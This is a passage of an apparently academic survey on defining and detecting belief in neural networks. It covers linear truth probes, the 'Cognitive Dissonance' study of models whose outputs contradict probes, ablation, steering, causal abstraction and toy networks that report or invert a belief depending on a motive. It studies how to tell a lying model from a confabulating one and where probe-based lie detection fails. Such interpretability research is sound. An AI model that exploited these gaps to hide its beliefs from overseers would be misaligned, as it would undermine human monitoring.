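The probe may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, and superseded scientific theories tend to sound plausible. The format of the text also matters. They trained the probe on plain sentences and applied it to sentences in a chat format. At layer 56 it still separated true sentences from false ones well (an AUROC of 0.92), but between layers 24 and 30 it did no better than chance. The 0.12 figure for Open Character Training matches the difference they report at layer 30 between falsehoods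 the character would have believed and those it would have rejected. At layer 56 that difference was 0.20.

Training can also rotate the truth direction. After Open Character Training, the average cosine between the old direction and a refitted one was only 0.40. A refitted probe indicated that the model had become less confident in modern truths that the character's era rejected, but the original probe did not. The model's behaviour fits the refitted probe's result better, since the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model. But it may have denied them because it was playing a character who would deny them. Under a probe-based definition, what this model believes depends on whether the probe was fitted before or after training.

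Another linear probe was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing falsehoods that a character such as Darwin would have believed from those the character would have rejected. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. The activations therefore encode the character's opinions as well as the model's own estimate of the truth, if that is what the truth probe detects. Which of the two a decoder finds depends on the labels used to train it.

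Role prompts barely changed the truth probe's output, whereas the prompts that Slocum and colleagues used often reversed it. The most likely reason is that their prompts contained arguments for a specific false claim, while a role prompt describes a person and the model has to infer what that person would believe.

### When the decoder and the output disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model is lying when it gives the wrong answer but a probe finds the right one in its activations. The paper studied two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For each question, it compared the probability that the model's output gave to the correct answer with the probability from a linear probe. When asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, for example, the model gave "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 20%, while the probe gave "yes" a 10%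 chance of being correct.

They sorted the disagreements into three types.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confabulation | The output is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure |
| "Deception" | The output is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | The output and the probe do well on different questions, so one is often unsure where the other is right |

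They used the quotation marks because they did not claim that the models intended to deceive anyone. Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and SciQ (science exam questions). They were common only on CREAK (true and false claims), where the probe also made many errors.

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all three datasets, by less than one percentage point for GPT-J on BoolQ but by more than 20 on CREAK. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to calibration. When a well-calibrated predictor gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. The probes were well calibrated, having learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When they finetuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's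 on SciQ and CREAK, but not on BoolQ. In a talk about *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper said the finetuned model also did better than probes trained on consistency instead of labels.

A weighted average of the probe's probabilities and the model's output probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on SciQ, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. If the probe had read the model's belief and the output were only a distorted report of it, the output would probably have added little.

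The proportions may be different in current models, which are much more capable and, as Ren and colleagues found, sometimes contradict their own neutral answers under pressure. But a model that confidently contradicts a probe isn't necessarily lying. The probe was trained to predict the facts, so it may have found the right answer in information that the model never combined. And even if the model says something it doesn't believe, it is lying only if it intends to mislead.

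Liu and colleagues describe their "deception" category as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another. Implanted false beliefs show that it isn't necessary either. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F but says 350°F to mislead a rival baker, its output is correct and a perfect decoder of its belief would be wrong, so the case would count as a probe error. A test for lies has to compare what the model says with what it believes, and a category defined by the facts can't do that when the belief is false.

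In the network Direct, the probe can be right and the output wrong when there may be no belief at all. If its weights on a and b are changed from 1 to 1.01, as before, and a = b = +1 and s = −1, a linear decoder at the hidden layer assigns a probability above 99% to the correct value, Y = +1, while the network outputs −0.98. This is "deception" by the definition above. But the decoder relies on multiplying a difference of about 0.02 in the hidden units by 500, and that difference moves the network's own output by only 0.02.

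## Whether the network uses what the decoder reads

In the altered version of Direct, a linear decoder can recover Y, but the network barely uses the information the decoder reads. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they fit classifiers to patterns of neural activity to work out what the patterns represent.

### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that an inference behind much of this work, which they call the "decoder's dictum", is false. According to the dictum, if an experimenter can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the patterns represent the information. The decoder is the experimenter's tool and need not resemble anything in the brain that reads the same activity. For example, a classifier trained on brain scans might tell faces from houses by combining signals that no single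 brain region receives together. Its success would then be weak evidence of what the brain represents.

According to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), calling information a representation implies that other brain regions read it out, and that this affects later processing and ultimately behaviour. The paper recommends testing this, where possible, by controlling the neural activity directly.

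Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, provide evidence against one possible defence of the dictum, that learning would hardly preserve information that nothing uses. They trained sentence models that predate transformers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some models, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A small perceptron fitted to predict tense from these models' sentence vectors was right 78–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 80–83% when the models had been trained on mixed tenses.

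Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained models on the full data but started from random word vectors, accuracy for tense was only 60–63%. So a network can retain information from one stage of training through a later stage where that information isn't useful. Language models also go through several stages of training, and a model may not use a property to answer a particular question even if that property was useful for predicting text.

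### Removing a direction

An experimenter can test whether a network uses what a linear probe reads by removing that information and checking whether the network still performs its task. This method is called ablation and has three steps.

1. Fit the probe and rescale its weights to a vector ŵ of length 1.
2. While the network runs, subtract the activation's component along that vector, so that h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.
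3. Compare the network's accuracy before and after, and repeat the test with random directions in place of ŵ.

Suppose a probe detects whether a subject is singular or plural. If the network uses that information, removing it should make the network worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy as showing that the network needs the information, and a drop near zero as showing that it doesn't.

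Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the subtraction usually leaves the information in place. Suppose an activation stores a fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if its later layers read the first copy and stays the same if they read the second, even though y is still available in both cases.

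To check how often this occurs, Jiang trained small networks of five designs on three tasks, such as tracking whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of ones (parity). After removing the probe's direction from each network, Jiang fitted a new probe. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

For a definition of belief, though, a large drop is more informative than a small one. The use condition is met if the network uses the decoded state, even if the same information is also stored elsewhere. If removing the first copy of y ruins the output, the network was using that copy. In Jiang's networks that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, while removing random directions with similar variance barely changed it. That is good evidence of use, although it doesn't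 show that the information was necessary. A drop near zero may mean only that the network uses another copy.

It also matters whether removing a decoded direction helps or hurts performance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage of training at which a 160-million-parameter model did worse than chance on prompts that repeated a name. A linear probe could tell whether the name had appeared before. Removing the probe's direction, which had seemed a likely cause of the errors, made the model do even worse. Removing random directions had little effect, though in a retrained copy the difference between their effect and that of the probe's direction was small. The model seems to have used the decoded information, but not in the way the experimenters were testing for.

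### Removing everything a linear probe can find

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes more than one direction. The experimenter fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. She then runs the network with all of those directions deleted from the activation and measures its behaviour.

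On parity and a permutation task, removing one direction had lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Amnesic probing removed 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they encode, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions, which removed at most 3.9%. The networks had depended on the information, and removing one direction was too weak a test to show it.

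The control is less helpful when an experimenter has to delete most of the activation. On the bracket task, probes still did better than chance after Jiang removed 100 of 128 directions, and deleting 100 random directions lowered the networks' accuracy by 31–64%. Jiang therefore also compared deletions of 32 directions. In the transformers, deleting the probes' directions lowered accuracy by 83%, while deleting random ones lowered it by 4%.

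Information was also hard to erase completely from larger networks. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, removing 256 of 768 directions reduced its accuracy on parity by 71%, compared with 2% for random directions. But in most of the pretrained runs, a probe could still do better than chance when the researcher stopped removing directions.

By contrast, one small network still solved the task after Jiang removed 23 directions from its last layer, even though new probes were then only 51.4% accurate on parity. The network presumably used a form of the information that linear probes couldn't read. Removing information this way means only that no decoder in the chosen family can find it. Amnesic probing was meant to check whether the network uses a decodable property, but it depends on the same choice of decoder family as decoding does.

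A state is necessary for a behaviour if the network can't produce the behaviour without it, and sufficient if putting that state in place is enough to produce the behaviour. Jiang tested sufficiency by copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on a corrupted version of that input. At layer 22 of Mamba-130M, this restored 97.5% of the difference between the outputs on parity, so the whole activation was nearly sufficient. But no single direction that Jiang tested there appeared necessary, since removing any one of them had no clear effect.

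### Pushing along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation instead of removing it:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. If v represents truth and the network uses it, a positive α should make the network treat false statements as true, and a negative α should make it treat true statements as false.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark changed activations along a truth direction while a language model processed a statement, and the model then treated false statements as true and true ones as false. They had prompted the model to label statements as true or false, so they knew which output the change should produce. Directions from mass-mean probes influenced the model's output more than directions from other probes, although the probes generalised about equally well when used as classifiers.

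In other studies, steering had no reliable effect. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested Gemma for the realization effect, in which people's willingness to take risks depends on whether a gain or loss is locked in or only on paper. A linear probe could tell whether a prompt described a locked-in or a paper outcome, even in prompts unlike those used to fit the direction. But pushing activations along that direction did not reliably change Gemma's choices between risks. Gemma may use the information for something else, or its later layers may read it along a different direction.

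An apparent effect can also come from how researchers combine their data. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered a model along a direction linked to errors spreading through its written reasoning. Steering had no effect within any of three types of example, but a first summary showed the error rate rising from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%. The higher figure came from pooling 66 examples of each type, whose error rates were 0%, about 0% and about 94%. These rates average about 31% under any steering, including in a random direction.

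Jiang describes earlier work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who showed that an intervention can change the output as if it had altered a feature, when it actually acted through a normally dormant pathway. An intervention large enough to change the network's behaviour may therefore create a state that the network would not otherwise use.

### Why the fitting method matters

Decoders with almost the same accuracy can point in very different directions, and the most accurate one may have no effect when used for steering. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens. They consider a probe that predicts a number by least squares, with an optional penalty λ on the sum of its squared weights (ridge regression). If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another, the weight on each component v is

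w = cov(v, f) / (σᵥ² + λ/n)

where cov(v, f) is its covariance with the target f in the data, σᵥ² is its variance and n is the number of examples. If v is unrelated to f, the covariance in a finite sample still won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is σᵥσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, the typical weight is therefore σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks.

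For example, suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A component that the network uses has a standard deviation of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, so it gets a weight of 0.5. An unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1. With λ = 80, the first weight hardly changes, but the second falls to about 0.01.

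Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One was a small transformer that predicts the outputs of a random process with three hidden states, for which they could calculate the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the states. The other was Llama-2-7B completing sentences about a famous person's birth year. For the probes, they chose the ridge penalty that gave the best results under intervention. They compared the probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which chooses directions by the effects of interventions instead of by decoding. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

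| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

In both networks, the probe without a penalty decoded best and steered worst. On Llama-2-7B, steering with it was no better than not intervening. In the small transformer, its directions were almost perpendicular to those that DAS found. Part of its success at decoding birth years may be due to overfitting, since the researchers evaluated the probes on the same 8,000 examples they used to fit them. Overfitting can't explain the result for the small transformer, where they used every possible sequence of up to eight outputs.

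This is a problem for any definition that uses the best-fitting linear decoder, as V-information does. The decoder for the altered Direct is an extreme case, because it relies on a component that barely varies. A cap on the weights would exclude that decoder, and a ridge penalty has much the same effect. But Emneby and colleagues don't claim that regularised probes always find the directions a network uses. They also chose the penalty by checking whether the output changed to the right birth decade, and for belief it is often unclear which change would be right.

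### When a direction mixes two properties

Even a direction that strongly affects behaviour may not isolate the property the experimenter intended. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Ayal Klein, 2026) gives an example. Let T be 1 if a statement has the property of interest and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if it has an unwanted property, which Klein calls a nuisance, and 0 otherwise. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every example with T = 1 above every example with T = 0, so both have a perfect AUROC. But only the second score changes when N changes and T stays the same.

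Klein measured this in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B by editing texts to change only the nuisance. In one test, probes were trained to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses' on data in which 90% of the surgeons were one gender and 90% of the nurses were the other. In Qwen, changing the gendered words and first name in a biography moved the occupation score by 9–42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on the probe, even though the probes were statistically equivalent in accuracy. The systematic effect mostly disappeared when gender and occupation were uncorrelated in the training data.

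Klein's experiment concerns what a score tracks in the text, and Klein does not claim to show what the models compute with it. But the result affects how to interpret steering. If a truth direction also contains some plausibility, pushing along it makes a statement look more plausible as well as more true. Either change could produce the model's new answer, and researchers could not tell which one did from the strength of the effect. Klein found that researchers could choose less sensitive probes, usually with little loss of accuracy, by testing them on examples where the usual correlation was reversed. For truth, those might be implausible truths and plausible falsehoods.

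### Why belief is harder to test than grammatical number

Changing a network's representation of grammatical number should affect the verb in the same way whatever the network's aims. But the effect of changing a belief should depend on those aims, with an honest network's reports moving in the opposite direction from a deceptive network's.

Intervening on Stepwise and Direct illustrates this. In Stepwise, whose output is c·s, changing c from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2 when s is +1 and lowers it by 2 when s is −1. Direct has no c, but we can shift its hidden units along the direction of a linear decoder for Y. If the decoder gives the same high score when T is 3 or −3 and the same low score when T is 1 or −1, its weights on the three units are in the ratio −1 : 1 : 1. Adding (−1, 1, 1) to the units changes the output by −1 − 2 + 2 = −1.

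| Intervention towards Y = +1 | Change in output when s = +1 | Change in output when s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, c raised from −1 to +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Direct, (−1, 1, 1) added to the hidden units | −1 | −1 |

Stepwise responds as we would expect if c were a belief and s determined whether to report it truthfully. Direct responds the same way for both values of s, and in the wrong direction for a truthful report. The intervention therefore reveals a difference between the two that no test of behaviour could.

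As with the Jacobian lens, averaging over both values of s would hide Stepwise's use of c. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish an edit's average effect over a set of prompts from its effect on a single prompt. In their terms, evidence about the average does not support conclusions about a single prompt. This matters because a definition of belief has to specify what a network believes on a given input, and a model that lies only occasionally may use its beliefs in opposite ways on different inputs.

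### Interventions with known and unknown goals

An experimenter who knows the network's goal can calculate how a change of belief should affect the network's behavior. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user over five rounds, learning the user's preferences from each choice. For any set of beliefs about those preferences, the experimenter can calculate which flight has the highest expected value for the user.

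One study compared two finetuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. The first had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the second from users' actual choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. Linear probes could decode beliefs about users' preferences from both models, though the first model's beliefs were closer to the ideal assistant's. The first model's recommendations were about as good as the ones its decoded beliefs implied. The second model's beliefs contained information that it did not use in its recommendations. Transferring beliefs from the first model to the second improved the second model's recommendations, but not to the first model's level.

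This is stronger evidence of use than an unexplained change in output, because the researchers had a theory of how the beliefs should affect the choice. But the effect did not depend on any single token or layer. And when the model's decoded beliefs were closer to the ideal assistant's, its probabilities for the three flights were not significantly closer.

An experimenter who doesn't know the goal can show that changing a state changes the output, but not that she has changed a belief. In Stepwise, reversing the sign of c has the same effect on the output as reversing the sign of s. Either change turns a true report of Y into a false one. To tell which number is the belief, she has to use the fact that c varies with a and b as Y does, while s is independent of them. So she still needs evidence from decoding, which would be weaker if the network were often wrong about Y.

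A researcher could also look at how widely the effects of an intervention on a language model spread. If she changes the model's belief about whether Paris is in France, it should answer questions about Paris differently and plan different journeys, but still answer questions about chemistry in the same way. If she makes the model dishonest, its answers about chemistry should change too. But changing a state that records only what the model intends to say about Paris would also leave its answers about chemistry unchanged. To distinguish such a state from a belief, she would need tasks in which the model acts on the location of Paris without stating it, such as booking a train.

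Another approach is to measure how one belief affects others instead of how it affects the output, since an honest model and a deceptive one should draw similar conclusions from the same premises. *Truth-value judgment in language models* moved a premise towards "false" and found that the probe's credence in related hypotheses changed accordingly. This approach doesn't require knowing the model's goals, but the experimenter reads both premise and hypothesis with the same decoder. The two should also move together if the decoder tracks what is true in a story, or what the model is merely supposing, rather than what the model believes.

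## Defining belief by matching interventions: causal abstraction

In the experiments described so far, researchers fitted a decoder and then tested whether the network used the information it decoded. In causal abstraction, a researcher instead starts by writing down a simple model of how the network might arrive at its output, then looks for parts of the network that respond to interventions as the parts of that model do. A definition of belief based on this method would include a use condition, because changing a matched part of the network has to change the network's output in the same way that changing the corresponding part of the model changes the model's output.

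### Causal models and interchange interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for each one that computes its value from the values of others. In the worked example, the report could come from a belief about whether a and b agree, together with a motive to tell the truth or to lie:

B = ab, M = s, R = B·M

B is the belief, M is the motive and R is the report. The report matches the belief when M is +1 and is the opposite of the belief when M is −1.

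An intervention overrides a variable's rule with a chosen value and recomputes whatever depends on that variable. In an interchange intervention, the chosen value is the one the variable takes on a second input, called the source. Suppose the base input is a = b = +1 and s = −1, so B is +1 and R is −1. In the source input, a and b differ, so B is −1. Copying the source's B into the base run changes R to (−1)·(−1) = +1. Under the model, the report after any such swap should be the source's ab times the base's s.

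The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network by replacing part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation and running the remaining layers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the causal model predicts. In the worked example, the base and source can each be any of eight inputs, so there are 64 possible swaps. Guessing would score 50%.

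### Alignment maps and how to find them

The difficulty is knowing which part of the activation to swap, since a network may spread one variable over many entries. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its two hidden units are

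h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂

h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

The hidden units h₁ and h₂ are the inputs x₁ and x₂ rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base value of x₁ with the source value should change the output to "true". But if we swap h₁ instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network outputs "false". If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true". With this rotation, every swap gives the right output.

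An alignment map φ is an invertible function that re-encodes activations in this way. To perform a swap, the researcher applies φ to the source and base activations, copies the aligned coordinates from the source to the base, and applies φ⁻¹ to the result. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between two models under interventions doesn't show where one model represents the other's variables. The alignment provides this information.

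Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a rotation by gradient descent. The researcher chooses how many coordinates to align, performs many swaps, and adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to those the causal model predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new swaps.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained on two pairs of objects to judge whether the objects match within both pairs or within neither. DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA to a causal model that first computes whether each pair matches. It also reached 100% IIA on a language model finetuned to judge whether one sentence entails another when they differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". In the language model, though, the aligned part contained separate representations of the two words instead of a representation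 of the relation between them. The first network's aligned parts could not be split into separate representations of the objects. This difference matters for belief because someone can know two facts without having drawn the conclusion that follows from them.

### A definition, and what it implies about Stepwise and Direct

Applied to belief, causal abstraction suggests this definition:

> A network has a belief variable at layer L if and only if there is an allowed alignment map and a choice of aligned coordinates such that every swap of those coordinates changes the network's report in the same way that swapping B changes the report in the causal model.

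This definition requires more than decodability. The aligned state must affect the report, and the direction of its effect must depend on the motive. Stepwise meets the definition at its first hidden layer, where swapping in the source's c makes the output the source's c times the base's s, exactly as the model predicts.

Direct has only one hidden layer, so suppose we give it an extra first layer that copies a, b and s. The results depend on what we swap.

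| Layer | What we swap | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, first hidden layer | c | 100% |
| Direct, copied inputs | b | 50% |
| Direct, copied inputs | ab, after a non-linear re-encoding | 100% |
| Direct, copied inputs | a and b together | 100% |
| Direct, copied inputs | a + b, after a rotation | 100% |
| Direct, later layer | The best choice under any alignment | 62.5% |

If we swap only b, Direct multiplies the source's b by the base's a and s. The result matches the prediction only when the base and source have the same a, which is half the time.

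The non-linear map reverses the sign of b whenever a is negative, which turns (a, b, s) into (a, ab, s). Applying it twice restores the original, so it is invertible. After we replace the base's second coordinate with the source's and undo the re-encoding, b has become the base's a times the source's ab. Direct multiplies this by the base's a and s. The two copies of the base's a cancel, leaving the source's ab times the base's s, as predicted.

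Swapping a and b together needs no re-encoding, because Direct then receives everything from the source that is relevant to Y. Any layer that preserves its input would pass in this way if the aligned part could be large enough, so a definition has to limit the size of the aligned part as well as the kind of map.

Even a strict limit on both doesn't help here. If we rotate the copied activation by 45 degrees, so that two of its coordinates become (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, we can swap only the first. Direct's later layers depend only on the total a + b + s, so they receive the source's a + b and the base's s, and the output is always right. A single coordinate and a rotation therefore give 100% IIA at a layer where linear decoders recover 0 bits about Y. This is possible because the definition doesn't require B to be a linear function of the aligned coordinate. The sum a + b is 2 or −2 when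 the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, so no threshold on it separates the two cases. To exclude this alignment, the definition would have to restrict how one reads the belief from the aligned part, which means choosing a decoder family after all.

At Direct's later layer, which keeps only the total T, no alignment is perfect. The base inputs (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1), written in the order a, b, s, both have T = 1, so both produce the activation (4, 2, 0). Suppose both are paired with the same source, whose a and b agree. The causal model predicts a report of −1 for the first base, where s is −1, and +1 for the second, where s is +1. But the base and source activations are the same in both cases, so under any alignment map the network gives the same output, which is wrong for one of the bases.

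The same reasoning gives the best possible score. For each pair of totals, the network gives one output after the swap, so the best it can do is match the more common of the two predictions. If both totals are 3 or −3, that prediction is always correct. If only one of them is, it is correct two times in three, and if neither is, five times in nine. Weighting these rates by how often each case occurs gives a maximum of 62.5%, or 40 swaps out of 64.

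### The theorem that any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the success of the copying layer is no accident. Their theorem covers any algorithm, meaning a causal model that computes the answers to some task, and any network such that:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts of finite length.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
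3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has room to give each variable of the algorithm its own entry, in the right order, with at least one entry left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map matches the algorithm to the network perfectly for all swaps of values that actual inputs can produce. The second assumption is realistic for language models, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved a version of it for trained and untrained transformers. The third can in principle fail for models with very large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can still produce nearly all their tokens.

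The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. It first re-encodes the activations that ordinary inputs produce so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole activation. This is possible because there are only countably many such activations, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values. If we then align one coordinate with B and swap it, that coordinate identifies the source input and the remaining coordinate still identifies the base input. Together they determine what the algorithm would output after the swap.

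Ordinary inputs never produce such a mixture, so the map can send it to any unused activation. The proof uses one that makes the network's remaining layers give the required output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Small changes to it don't change the network's answer, so uncountably many nearby activations also work, and each mixture can have its own. In effect, the map computes the algorithm's answer and then finds an activation that makes the network give it. A sufficiently powerful probe has the same fault when it computes a property that the network never computed.

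The altered version of Direct, whose weights on a and b are 1.01 instead of 1, is a small example of the construction. In its later layer, inputs that differ in Y or s no longer share an activation. A non-linear map can therefore put Y in one coordinate and s in another, and use a third to separate the remaining cases. Swapping Y sometimes creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, and the map sends each of these combinations to an unused activation that gives the right output. Changing two weights by 1% raises the best possible IIA from 62.5% to 100%, much as it raised the V-information.

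If a definition of belief allows every alignment map, any network that meets the other assumptions and outputs sab has a belief variable for Y. Whether it has one then depends only on its outputs. But outputs could not distinguish Stepwise from Direct, which was the reason for looking inside the network.

### Experiments on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. For the non-linear maps, they used a reversible network, a neural network designed to have an exactly computable inverse. They compared these with rotations and with maps that leave the activation unchanged.

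On the equality task, they trained a perceptron with three hidden layers of 16 units until it was more than 99% accurate. With rotations, IIA for the two algorithms that compute equalities fell substantially at the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments, which suggests that the equalities are easiest to find early in the network. This pattern disappeared with non-linear maps, for which IIA was close to perfect at every layer. On an untrained perceptron with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs.

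They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task.

| Pythia models | IIA with non-linear maps |
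|---|---|
| Untrained, all four sizes | Perfect |
| Trained, 160M and 410M, which can do the task | Near-perfect |
| Trained, 31M and 70M, which cannot | Lower than for the untrained versions |

These results go beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover models that fail the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that IIA was lower for the small trained models because their activations had come to lie mostly along a few directions, which would make the necessary information harder to reach.

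Linear maps behaved more as one would hope. On the 410M model, their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the variable is encoded linearly, but that they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. The dilemma in the paper's title is that restricting the maps to linear ones may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but without some restriction the method can find any variable. There is no agreed way to balance accuracy against complexity.

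Some attempts failed. For an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and computes everything else in one step, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, IIA on those swaps exceeded 99%, but with 1.28 million it stayed at or below 55% even on the training swaps. A suitable map may therefore exist but be too complicated for the reversible network to represent. Among five retrained versions of the 410M model, they also found no good alignment for one that could do the task, and they think this is probably because the map was poorly trained.

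### Does it matter whether the map can be learned?

Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting. One could therefore require the alignment to generalise, but testing it on held-out sentences isn't strict enough. In the main Pythia experiments, the maps worked on the untrained models even though no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets.

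A stricter test did separate trained from untrained models. When the researchers trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410M model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still worked perfectly and linear ones worked reasonably well, presumably because it processed all names the same way and the maps didn't have to rely on particular names, as the untrained model's map had.

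Testing the alignment on subjects it wasn't fitted to is the most promising repair for a definition of belief, and it resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition. For example, a researcher could fit the alignment to statements about cities and test it on statements about plants. The definition would then have to say which subjects to hold out and how to train the map. It would also have to require that this training finds the map, because when a network solves the task, the theorem guarantees that a map exists that works for every input, including the held-out ones. But failing to find a map is weak evidence that none exists, since no good alignment was found even for the version that could do the task.

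### Illusions with linear maps

Rotations can also mislead, because a swap can act through the normally dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such cases may result from particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that an intervention that uses directions the later layers ignore is not inherently wrong. Whether this is a problem depends partly on how one defines causation, according to Sutter and colleagues' summary of the exchange.

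*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related illusion that needs no dormant pathway. Suppose a language model has a direction n that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. We add one unit, g, that records the gender of the sentence's subject and has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before, but an alignment map can use a coordinate that combines g and n, at 45 degrees to both directions.

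Suppose every subject in a test set is singular, so n is always −1, and let g be −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". If the base sentence is about a man and the source is about a woman, swapping the combined coordinate adds 3 to both g and n. This raises n to 2, and the verb changes from "is" to "are". If the base is about a woman and the source is about a man, n falls to −4 and the verb stays "is". Tests using only pairs of different genders would perfectly match the false hypothesis that women take plural verbs, although the network never uses g.

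Including pairs of the same gender would expose the error in this case. When both sentences are about women, the swap changes nothing, so the verb stays "is", but the hypothesis predicts "are". IIA over all pairs is therefore 75%. Real networks may be harder to check. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS found parasite features in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps from a class only slightly broader than rotations. They conclude that matching a causal model under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

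A network might contain an unused record of some fact and, separately, a direction that pushes its reports towards "yes". An alignment that combined the two could look like a belief that guides the network's reports. The record could be decoded, and steering along the direction would change the reports, but the network itself would not connect them.

Allowing only swaps that produce activations the network could reach on its own would prevent some of these illusions, but not all. It would exclude the rotated alignment for Direct. For example, if the base has a = +1 and b = −1 and the source has both at +1, swapping a + b gives a = 2 and b = 0, which no input produces. But the non-linear re-encoding of Direct's inputs would pass, since every swap under it yields values of +1 and −1, and swapping a and b together would also pass.

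### Several causal models for one network

Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal explanations of a network need not be unique. Several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match different parts of it.

For example, let U be +1 if a, b and s are all equal and −1 otherwise, and let V be +1 if most of the three are positive and −1 if most are negative. Then U·V = sab in all eight cases. A causal model that computes U and V and multiplies them has the same form as the one with belief and motive, and it makes the same predictions about ordinary outputs. At Direct's later layer, each of the four possible activations corresponds to one combination of U and V, so a non-linear alignment matches this model perfectly. If we treat U as B, the same alignment gives the best possible score, 62.5%, for the model with belief and motive.

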